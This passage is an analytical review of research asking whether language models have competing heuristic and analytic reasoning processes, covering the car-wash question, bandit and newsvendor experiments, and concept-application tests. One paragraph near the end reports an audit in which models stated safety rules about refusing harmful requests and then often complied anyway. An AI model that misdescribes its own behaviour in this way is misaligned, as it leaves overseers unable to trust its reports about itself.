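# Do language models have conflicting heuristic and analytical reasoning processes?

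## What the question means and what each answer predicts

Large language models, which power chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. Researchers have begun to ask whether these models have anything like the two kinds of thinking that many psychologists find in people, a quick kind that uses rules of thumb and a slower kind that works out the answer.

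A question about a car wash has become the standard example. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a February 2026 social-media post, whose author asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive.

Ignorance of the requirement is a poor explanation, because models can state it and still get the answer wrong. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), 20 runs of nearly the same question under one long prompt produced seven answers that mentioned where the car had to be, but only two of those recommended driving. Four other answers recommended driving without mentioning the requirement. A script scored the answers by searching for set phrases and may have misclassified a few, but it seems an answer could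 state the requirement or follow it without doing both. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes an answer in which an assistant called the question "trickier than it sounds" but still recommended walking, and gave difficulty with walking as the only reason to drive.

A knowing-doing gap is a case in which a model states or computes what should be done and then does something else. A heuristic is a shortcut that answers from an easily available cue, such as nearness, familiarity or past reward, and is often but not always right. An analytic process derives the answer by applying a rule or a calculation to the relevant facts. Dual-process theories in psychology hold that both kinds of process shape human judgement and that they can disagree. A dual-process explanation of the example would be that the short distance triggered a heuristic that favoured walking, an analytic process supplied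 the requirement about the car, and the heuristic determined the choice. But a program could give exactly the same answers without containing two processes, and even without the requirement affecting its choice.

### The human theory and its evidence

The theory goes back to a card puzzle called the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". They pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a card with a B and a number other than 3 can break the rule, so the correct picks are the B and the number that isn't 3. Most people pick the B and the 3. They still tend to pick those two when the rule is negated ("if there is a B, there is not a 3"), and then they happen to be correct.

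Wason and Jonathan Evans reported in 1975 that people's reasons changed with the rule, although their choices hardly did. Given the negated rule, people said they were looking for a card that would break it, which is sound logic. Given the plain rule, they said they were looking for cards that would confirm it. The reasons looked like rationalisations of a choice already made, probably by simply matching the cards to the letters and numbers in the rule. In a follow-up experiment, separate groups were each told that a different solution to a problem was correct and asked to justify it. People found reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were mostly confident in them.

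Evans developed this into a heuristic-analytic theory, in which heuristic processes first pick out what seems relevant and suggest an answer, and analytic processes then reason from that first impression, often in its support. On this account, a person can reason competently and still defend a mistake. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes the car-wash failure in a similar way: when a model's answer comes first, the reasoning after it tends to be advocacy for that answer. In one example, the model's text raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, the one consideration that could have exposed the error, and then dropped it.

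Rationalised card choices show that people can produce reasons after they have answered, but not that an analytic process competes to determine the answer. To test for that competition, experimenters use conflict items, which are questions where a named heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes three experiments from 1983 in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. When belief and logic agreed, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. When the two disagreed, they accepted 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 71% of invalid arguments with believable ones. One invalid argument with a believable conclusion was: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive,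 therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones, and people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable.

So belief and logic both affect people's answers. Evans and Stanovich concede to their critics that a single process could take both into account. Their argument for two processes rests on experiments that hinder one process but not the other. When people had a time limit or had to keep other material in memory, their answers became less logical and more influenced by belief. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both belief and logic would have had less influence.

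Evans and Stanovich distinguish the two kinds of process by whether they need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Analytic processes ("Type 2") need it, and use it to reason about hypothetical situations without confusing them with the actual one. Heuristic processes ("Type 1") run automatically once something triggers them. Popular accounts emphasise other contrasts, such as fast against slow or biased against correct, but these only tend to accompany the difference in working memory. Analytic reasoning can introduce its own errors, and a heuristic can be right, depending largely on the setting. Evans and Stanovich call a setting benign when it offers well-practised cues that work, and hostile when it offers none or when someone has arranged the cues to exploit people who rely on them. The car-wash question is hostile in roughly the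 second sense, because a short distance is usually a good reason to walk and the question includes that cue in a case where it misleads.

Steven Sloman looked for more direct evidence of two systems. In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), he distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, from a rule-based one, and argued that the two can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time. His criterion is that a person feels pulled towards two contradictory answers at once. The best-known example involves a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In some trials, more than 80% of people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one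 of its parts. Sloman wrote that he could follow the proof and still feel pulled towards the wrong answer. He compared this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after one has measured them.

Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, agrees that one reasoning system cannot give contradictory outputs for one input, and that simultaneous contradictory beliefs would therefore count heavily against a single system. But he argues that no one has shown such a case. In Sloman's examples, people may hold first one answer and then the other. The claim that the two Linda answers coexist relied on the introspection of Sloman and five department colleagues, who were not naive subjects. Wavering would not show that two answers coexist either, because a person can waver when a single line of reasoning contains an uncertain premise.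 Mugg prefers a behavioural test. If people who have accepted the correct answer must keep suppressing the old one, the effort should measurably drain their mental resources. Evans and Stanovich, who do believe in two processes, reject the criterion because they think the processes can conflict without simultaneous contradictory beliefs.

Wim De Neys and others have looked for conflict without relying on people's reports of how they feel. They compare a conflict problem with a version where the heuristic and the rule give the same answer. Suppose drawing a red marble wins a prize, and one tray has 1 red marble out of 10 while another has 9 out of 100. Many people feel drawn to the second tray, although its odds are worse. If the second tray has 11 red marbles instead, it has both more red marbles and better odds. Someone who noticed no conflict should handle both versions the same way, but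 people often take longer on the conflict version, even when they then give the heuristic answer. So the rule may still have been part of someone's thinking when they answer wrongly. However, a sizeable share of people who chose the wrong tray showed no sign of noticing a conflict, and in base-rate problems the effect appears mostly when the probabilities are extreme.

### How a conflict could end

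If there are two processes, something must determine which one produces the answer. Evans distinguished three possibilities in *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning* (2007). In the pre-emptive model, a decision at the outset selects either the heuristic or the analytic process, and only that process produces an answer. In Sloman's parallel-competitive model, both processes run in parallel and each produces an answer, so the answers may conflict. In the default-interventionist model, which Evans and Stanovich prefer, the heuristic process produces a default answer, which the analytic process may then change.

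One simple additive model of response probabilities fits all three accounts. If 30 people out of 100 get a conflict item right, that score could arise in three ways. Perhaps 30 set out to calculate and 70 never did. Perhaps all 100 calculated, and the calculation prevailed over the shortcut in 30 of them. Or perhaps all 100 began with the shortcut and 30 revised it. Evans found a similar ambiguity in the better performance of more able people, who may reason analytically more often or may do it better when they do. Either explanation could also account for a gap in accuracy between a small language model and a large one.

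Other psychologists think one kind of process is enough. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and that belief bias is a conflict between rules within a single kind of process. Evans and Stanovich answer that "rule" is too broad a term to settle the question, because anything a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense, whether one mechanism or two carries them out. Another objection is that thinking varies by degrees, from casual to careful, with no sharp break. They reply that this variation lies within analytic thinking, which can be hasty or careful and still differ in kind from intuitive thinking. Mugg places the burden of proof on those who posit two systems, arguing that if one system explains the data equally well, it should be preferred because it assumes less. Psychologists also dispute whether evidence like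 that from time-pressure experiments can ever prove that there are separate systems. The one-process view should be taken at least as seriously for language models as it is in psychology, since nobody starts with an independent reason to believe that a network contains two reasoners.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Within a layer, a step called attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the last token of the question can carry information about both "50 metres" and "wash my car". A second step transforms each vector separately. Both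 steps add their results to the existing vector, so it is a running total. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

After the last layer, the program scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the token's stored vector with the hidden state at the final position. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the layers again to get the next one.

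For a choice between two one-token answers the arithmetic is short. Let h be the final hidden state, w the stored vector for "walk" and v the one for "drive". The scores are w · h and v · h, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is then

log-odds = (w − v) · h

A log-odds of zero means no preference, and a positive log-odds means a preference for walking. Because h is a running total, the log-odds is also a total, apart from a rescaling at the end, so we can divide it into each layer's contribution towards walking or driving. Every transformer's architecture adds up contributions at the point where it answers, whatever produced them, so finding that they add up there is not evidence against two processes.

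Each pass through a model uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is. The model can extend its computation by writing text, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Reasons written before an answer can therefore affect that answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), for instance, a template made the model fill in a line headed "Task" before it advised on the car wash. In one condition, that line centered on the car in all 17 correct runs and on the person in all three failed runs. Reasons written before an answer are called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Rationale is the broader term for any reasons a model writes, before or after its answer.

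The same weights produce every answer, so in one sense a language model has only one process, but researchers usually mean something narrower. Some mean a pattern in behaviour, a particular way in which answers depend on the question. Li and colleagues use this sense and disclaim any conclusion about internal computation. Others mean a route through the network, a set of components that carries one kind of information (such as the distance) to the answer and that an experimenter could disable without disturbing the route for another kind (such as the need to bring the car). Others mean a stage in time, and contrast the immediate answer with the answer after a chain of thought, although the same weights produce both. Evidence for a process in one sense is not automatically evidence for a process in another.

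Borrowing the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from psychology adds to the confusion. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published guide for engineers, Roitman (2026) calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines", partly because they generate text token by token, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. By that definition, an assistant's instant answer of "walk" already comes from System 2. Evans and Stanovich would object that analytic thinking tends to be slow and serial but isn't defined by those features.

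Some of the human tests are hard to apply to language models. De Neys treats a longer response time as a sign of conflict, but a model's forward pass has a fixed depth, so nothing within it corresponds to a longer response time. The text written so far may be the closest thing to working memory, though the resemblance is loose. Sloman's criterion depends on what the reasoner feels, and nobody knows whether a model feels anything. A split in the probabilities can't replace that feeling as evidence, because a model that gives "walk" 70% and "drive" 30% might contain two opposed conclusions or one calculation with an uncertain result. Mugg's point about wavering applies here too. However, an experimenter can read every hidden state in an open model, change it and rerun the question, which no psychologist can do with a person.

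### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis, (a), is that the model contains two separable, competing processes, one that derives an answer from the cue and one that derives an answer from the rule. On a conflict item the two answers differ. If (a) is true, hidden states should carry both answers on conflict items for at least part of the computation, in at least some of the runs that end in the wrong answer. (On the pre-emptive model, only one answer would ever form.) An experimenter should also be able to weaken either process while leaving the other intact. The model's final answers should depend on how the conflict is resolved. If the analytic process takes control whenever its rule applies, the rule determines the answer however strong the competing cue is (gating), and the model says "drive" as firmly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres. If the processes run in parallel and the stronger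 one determines the answer, the model may still say "walk" when the car wash is near enough. Gating would therefore be good evidence that the rule controls the choice, but its absence would not refute (a).

Hypothesis (b) holds that a single decision process adds up cues, and that the rule is one of them. This should produce what Li and colleagues describe as an additive shift, in which the rule moves the preference by a fixed amount and a strong enough cue can still outweigh it. If f(d) is the log-odds in favour of walking to a place at distance d when no car is needed there, the car-wash requirement should change the log-odds to about f(d) + δ, where δ is negative and roughly the same at every distance. To illustrate the failure with invented figures, nearness might contribute +6 at 50 metres and the requirement −4, giving a total of +2 and making "walk" about 88% likely. At two kilometres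 nearness may contribute only +1, so the total falls to −3 and "walk" drops to about 5%. The requirement has the same effect in both cases, but someone who saw only the longer trip would conclude that the model understood it. On this hypothesis, the model does not produce a separate, conflicting answer that is then overridden. Making the rule more prominent should help gradually, much as making the distance less prominent does.

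Under hypothesis (c), the choice comes from many narrow heuristics, each tied to particular words and situations, and the process that states the rule has little effect on it. A model might then correctly explain why the car must be at the car wash, much as it might complete a familiar proverb, while "50 metres" and "walk or drive" determine its advice. If so, how well a model states rules should be a poor predictor of how well it follows them, and small changes of wording should change its answers in irregular ways that no single weighting of cues explains. Selectivity should also be low. Selectivity is how much more often a model picks the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies than when it does not. A model that answers "drive" to every question about a car wash, including one about buying a gift card there, has a selectivity of zero, however well it scores on the original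 question.

The most specific predictions of (c) are about the model's hidden states. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, might well find the rule there, since the model needs it to recite it. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Under (c), patching the state that carries the rule should change the recitation but not the choice, whereas under (a) and (b) it should change both.

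Much of the evidence will fit more than one of these hypotheses. For example, each can explain the effect of the template's "Task" line. On (a), writing the line allowed an analytic process to operate; on (b), it gave the requirement more weight; and on (c), a sentence about getting a car somewhere is itself a cue for "drive", with no rule involved. Hypothesis (b) and the parallel version of (a) are even harder to tell apart, because both can produce the same additive curve, as Evans's models did for people. They differ in whether the cue and the rule each produce a separate answer before the two are combined, which probably can't be determined from answers alone, however many are collected.

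## Models that state a rule correctly and then act against it

In the car-wash answers, it is often unclear whether a model worked out the requirement before giving its advice. This is easier to check when the rule is a formula, because an experimenter can compare the model's calculation with the correct one and then look at what the model did. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in research on learning from reward. A player has a limited number of presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons (the "arms"). Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. A player who settles early on a button that has given good rewards may never find a better one.

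The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule deals with this by giving each button a score, and the player presses the button with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, N is the number of presses of that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player presses the button more often. An untried button has N = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before comparing them. The model in the experiment wrote out this version. For some training data, Schmied and colleagues used a simpler bonus, √(1/N), and also had the program try every button first.

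Suppose a player has pressed blue twice for an average of 0.5, green seven times for an average of 0.8, and red never. Then t is 9. Blue's bonus is 1.48 and its score 1.98, while green's bonus is 0.79 and its score 1.59. Red's score is infinite, so the rule picks red. (With the simpler bonus, blue scores 1.21 and green 1.18, and the rule still picks red.) In this experiment, Schmied and colleagues call choosing blue "greedy", because it has the best score among the buttons already tried, and choosing red "optimal". Elsewhere in the paper, a greedy choice is the tried button with the best reward, which would be green, with its average of 0.8.

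Schmied and colleagues prompted Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the score of every button (approximately if necessary) and choose accordingly, all in one reply. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, making 3,200 decisions. The researchers counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest score in the model's calculations also had the highest true score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By that standard, 87% of the rationales were correct, but the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal choice only 21% of the time.

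### What the percentages count

Schmied and colleagues report these figures inconsistently. Their introduction says that 64% of the actions that followed a correct rationale were greedy, but the later figure is 58%, and an appendix gives the share of correct rationales as 89% rather than 87%. It is also unclear what the 58% is a share of. The caption describes it as a share of the correct rationales, but describes the 87% as the sum of a row in the same chart, which suggests that the entries in that row are shares of all decisions. If so, the model made the greedy choice after about 67% of its correct rationales and the optimal choice after about 24%. On either reading, greedy choices were nearly three times as common as optimal ones.

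The definition of "greedy" matters more, because it covers only choices made while at least one button remained untried. Once the player has tried every button, the best score among tried buttons is the best score overall, and Schmied and colleagues count that choice as optimal. In a separate test with ten buttons, Gemma2 27B had tried 6.5 of them on average after 50 presses and had mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten presses. A model that stops exploring can add a greedy choice to the count at every remaining step. The 58% may therefore reflect one failure repeated many times in each run, and it shouldn't be read as well over a thousand independent cases in which the model followed a shortcut instead of its calculation.

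A correct rationale is easy to produce while any button remains untried, because the model can get the highest score right without calculating anything. It only has to write that untried buttons have infinite scores. In the one reply that Schmied and colleagues print, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave them scores of 1.17 and 1.47, although the rewards it listed put both scores near 1.6. It gave the other buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

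In this example, the action agreed with the conclusion the model had written just before it, and the contradiction was between two lines of the rationale. A preference for a button that had already given a reward could explain the contradiction, but so could a mistake in applying the rule. The model listed blue and green separately with finite numbers and grouped the untried buttons on a line that ended in infinity, so it may have compared only the finite numbers. An experimenter could test this by replacing infinity with a large number, such as 1,000. If the model then chose an untried button, the original failure would have had little to do with a preference for past reward. People also make mistakes in applying rules they know, which is one reason psychologists distinguish competence from performance.

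Some other explanations for the gap are less likely. A difference between prompts can't explain it, because the model stated the rule and chose a button within a single reply. The token limit is also an unlikely cause, since it was 2,048 tokens per step, eight times the limit in the paper's other experiments. If a reply contained no valid choice, the program pressed a random button, which would add noise but wouldn't favour buttons already tried.

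The infinite score is the most interesting detail for the three hypotheses. If a single process added up cues and used the written scores as one of them, an infinite score should have outweighed any average reward. The model's choices depended on something else, at least at that point. This fits hypothesis (c), in which the model recites the rule and chooses by other means, but it also fits a version of (a) in which the heuristic process overrides the analytic one. We can't tell from the text whether the hidden states still marked an untried button as the best choice.

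### Exploration, training and planning

Schmied and colleagues also had a program make the model press every button once at the start, before letting it choose freely. Gemma2 27B then played almost as well as the UCB algorithm. They conclude that the model can choose well once it has enough information, but is weak at exploring. That seems right, but the change also removes every situation in which "greedy" and "optimal" differ, so the result can't show how the model would resolve a conflict between them.

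They then trained smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. The share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. Both models also earned higher total rewards. When the training included a bonus for each untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap only in the 27-billion model, which did not have this training, and they report no UCB test on any model after it. They showed that the smaller models came to explore more, which could happen without any change in how a stated rule affects a choice.

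In a further experiment, Schmied and colleagues trained models to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm. One set of games included the written calculation before each press, and the other included only the presses. Both kinds of training brought the model close to the algorithm's performance, so a model can learn to act much as the rule requires without writing the rule down. The written calculation therefore isn't necessary for making the right choice on this task, and it wasn't sufficient for Gemma2 27B.

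The size of the model affects which shortcut it uses. When the history repeated one button many times, the 2-billion-parameter model mostly chose that button even if another had given a higher reward, and at its worst it did so 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the button with the best past reward instead. A still larger model might use neither shortcut, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests on frontier models.

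*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in small models that search scientific papers to answer questions. A model may correctly identify that the answer is probably in a different section and then repeat the same search, or it may keep searching when it already has enough evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the knowing-doing gap is the cause. To address it, they have the model draft a plan before it acts, and they train the plan and its execution with separate rewards. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 5.5% and 3.2% across two benchmarks, on a score that combines accuracy with the number of steps taken. Shorter searches could mean that plans had begun to control the models' actions, or that the training had simply taught the models when to stop.

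### Calculating the right order and then changing it

The bandit rationales were correct by a lenient standard. A stronger case would be a model that calculates the right number, writes it down and then chooses a different one. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, claim to have found this in a classic inventory problem. A seller must decide how many units to order before knowing the demand, and unsold units are worthless. If each unit costs c and sells for p, the order q* that maximises expected profit satisfies

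F(q*) = (p − c) / p

where F(q) is the probability that demand is no higher than q. The reason is that an extra unit is worth ordering only while its chance of selling, multiplied by the price, is above its cost. Liu and colleagues set the price at 12 francs and had demand vary evenly between 1 and 300. At a cost of 3 francs the ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

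Two OpenAI models (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and the much smaller LLaMA-8B made this decision over 15 rounds, with feedback after each round, and the experimenters ran each condition ten times. In the first experiment, the prompt did not include the formula. GPT-4 ordered an average of 182 units when the cost was low and 175 when it was high, a difference of 7 when it should have been 150. GPT-4o ordered 176 and 169. LLaMA-8B ordered 148 and 158, so it bought more when the product was more expensive. People in an earlier experiment had ordered 177 and 134. All these averages are closer than they should be to 150, the middle of the range, as if the models and people had started there and adjusted too little.

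These averages don't establish a knowing-doing gap, since a model that had never worked out the formula could produce the same averages. Liu and colleagues report that some models calculated the optimal order in their reasoning and then adjusted it because of perceived risk or expected demand, but they don't report how many replies did this.

In two further experiments, the prompt included the formula. One of these also moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that any order in that range would make a profit. In that experiment, GPT-4o came within about one unit of the best order at either cost. GPT-4 ordered 13 units too few at the low cost and 5 too many at the high one. LLaMA-8B ordered 123 units too few at the low cost, which is about two-fifths of the whole range of demand. Liu and colleagues report this as a deviation of about 11%, a smaller figure because the orders were so large.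 LLaMA-8B's rationales contained miscalculations, such as multiplying the average demand by the wrong ratio.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the biases persist even with the formula, and so result from the models' architecture rather than a lack of knowledge. Their results support a weaker claim. With the formula in the prompt, GPT-4o's error nearly vanished and most of GPT-4's did too, as one would expect if the models had previously lacked the formula or failed to think of it. LLaMA-8B often failed to apply the formula correctly, which is a failure of calculation. That leaves only GPT-4's remaining error as possible evidence for their conclusion. The three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't single out architecture as the cause.

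The best evidence that GPT-4 overrode its own calculation is a reply in which it wrote, "The formula suggests an order of 225, but I adjust to 210". Liu and colleagues place this reply in the high-cost condition, where the best order was 75. If they are right, GPT-4 misapplied the formula and then adjusted a number that was three times the best order. If they mislabelled the condition, GPT-4 stated the correct order and then departed from it, but only slightly. Ordering 210 instead of 225 reduces expected profit by less than half a percent and makes unsold stock less likely, so a cautious manager might well do the same. The prompts also included an instruction to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little, which encourages this kind of adjustment.

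Liu and colleagues explain the results by hypothesis (a), proposing what they call a dual representation mechanism, in which an analytical module and a heuristic module operate at the same time and compete. Their evidence is the models' orders and written reasons, and they measured nothing inside any model. A single process that weighed the formula against the risk of unsold stock would also lower the order from 225 to 210 and follow the formula more closely when the prompt made it more prominent.

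### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can also explain a concept in one conversation and misapply it in another. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) observe that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku correctly, for example, can almost certainly recognise one. They use the term "potemkin", after the fake villages in the story about Prince Potemkin, for cases where a model answers such questions correctly but still misapplies the concept. In their opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

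Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because random guessing would get half of the classifications right and the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that 1 represents guessing. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is the lowest error rate of the three tasks.

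Definitions of well-known concepts probably appear many times in a model's training data, while the test examples were mostly new. The experimenters also asked for the definition and its application in separate prompts, so the model's definition wasn't in its context when it applied the concept, whereas Gemma2 27B's scores were in its context when it chose a button. Some of the failures might disappear if the model had to write the definition first. The tasks could also simply be hard. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to that objection with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but scores from people on the same questions would be more convincing. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

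Another objection is that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, in people as well as in models. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to be credited with the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. However, their measure of later performance required ten further correct answers, and a model that was right 90% of the time would succeed in only about 35% of attempts, if its errors were independent.

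To find out whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, the experimenters asked each model to write an example or a non-example and later asked it whether its own text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. This means that GPT-4o's two answers disagreed about 32% of the time and o3-mini's less than 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues take such disagreement to mean that a model contains conflicting ideas of the same concept. But a model with a single idea of rhyme could still write a bad rhyme and later recognize it as bad, because it writes a poem one token at a time and may reach the end of a line with no good rhyme available, whereas it judges the finished poem as a whole.

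The models that contradicted themselves most were also not the ones that made the most mistakes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a self-disagreement score of 0.61, but its failure rate on generation tasks was the lowest of the seven models (23%). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a self-disagreement score of only 0.04 and still failed 52% of the editing tasks. Internal conflict might explain some of GPT-4o's errors, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek-R1's.

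In an automated version of the test, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and then marked its own answers. The error rate was about 31%, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. In one case, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but then marked that answer as wrong. Such errors show that models are unreliable, but not that they followed a shortcut instead of a rule, because the questions weren't designed to suggest a particular wrong answer.

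The test also provides little evidence about hypothesis (c), which predicts that a model's ability to state a rule is a poor guide to whether it follows the rule. Testing this requires comparing concepts that a model defines correctly with concepts it defines incorrectly, but 94% of the definitions were correct, which left few incorrect ones.

### Whether explaining and doing use separate pathways

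Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models explain procedures by one route and carry them out by another. In the leading example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21. Asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly, used the same two numbers as its example and concluded that 9.90 was larger. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to next-token training, in which a model learns descriptions of procedures and examples of their results as separate patterns, and nothing makes the description guide the calculation. Zhang adds that the network's layers can only approximate exact arithmetic, so reliable execution is impossible.

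The example counts against the strongest part of this argument, because Claude Sonnet 4 compared the two numbers correctly when the comparison was part of a lesson. Its failure therefore depended on context and wasn't a general inability. GPT-4o also said that 9.11 was greater and cited software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Perhaps the bare question suggested version numbers, while the lesson suggested decimals. A familiar cue would then be competing with a rule, which could happen within a single pathway.

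Zhang's evidence for a physical separation comes from t-SNE plots, which compress long vectors into two dimensions, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. Zhang acknowledges that such plots may miss relevant structure. A more basic problem is that an explanation of a procedure and a worked calculation contain different words, so their vectors could form separate clusters even if the same components produced both. To show that the pathways are separate, an experimenter would need to disable one and find that the other still worked.

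The argument also applies mainly to models that answer without tools or a long chain of thought. Zhang cites a proof that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems it couldn't solve in a single pass, but regards this as a way around the limitation. Zhang expects reasoning models to face similar constraints, but leaves testing this to future work. A claim about the limits of an architecture needs evidence from the newest models that use it, and all the models in the experiments described so far, including Gemma2, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier. These results therefore don't show that a model released in 2026 has the same gap.

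### Rules for other people and rules for oneself

People sometimes reason correctly by a rule and then disapprove of someone else who does the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, looked for this in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their first study, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one of them is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. It then learned that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Bayes' rule says how these numbers should fit together:

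chance of being the doctor, given the surgery = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·n)

Here a is the initial chance that this person is the doctor, d is the share of such doctors who perform surgery, and n is the share of such nurses who do.

The models' second estimates were close to what the rule gives when applied to their own figures, but this is weak evidence that they combined the initial chance with the new information as Bayes' rule requires. In 99 to 100% of trials the models put n at exactly zero, and the rule then gives 100% whatever the initial chance was. The order of the questions also made a large difference. All 210 of Claude's second estimates were exactly 100% when it had estimated the surgery rates first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last. Having the zero already in the conversation may have led Claude to answer 100%.

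In the social part of the research, the models judged the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had given the same statistical answer. Vitali and Banaji report that the models condemned this person more than human participants did. This conflict is less direct than the one in the bandit study, because the models answer one question about probability and another about a person, and never have to act on Bayes' rule. One can consistently think that an inference is correct and that it was unkind or sexist to say it aloud. A low competence rating is harder to defend, since drawing a correct inference is some evidence of competence. But both companies train their models to meet standards of acceptable behaviour, and a learned disapproval of stereotypes could lower the rating without any second process of statistical reasoning.

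Models also break rules they state about their own behaviour. An audit of four frontier models had each model state its safety rules for 45 categories of harm, then checked its responses to harmful requests against them. Models that claimed they would always refuse a certain kind of request often complied when given one. Reasoning models followed their stated rules most consistently, but they failed to state a rule for 29% of the categories. A model's stated rule is partly a prediction about its own behaviour, and training can teach a model when to refuse without teaching it to describe what it has learned. If the description was wrong from the start, the model was following its actual rule and had described it inaccurately.

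## Tests that set a tempting cue against the correct rule

On a conflict item, a model that follows the heuristic makes a predictable mistake, which narrows down the possible causes. In most of the tests above, nobody knew in advance which wrong answer a shortcut would produce, so a mistake could have had many causes.

A conflict item needs a control. If a model accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, it may have relied on belief, or it may be poor at logic and accept the same argument on any topic. Changing the topic so that the conclusion is unbelievable would show whether belief made a difference. Correct answers are ambiguous too, since a model may answer "drive" to every question about a car wash. The control is a question with the same short distance but no need for the car, where the correct answer is "walk".

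### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

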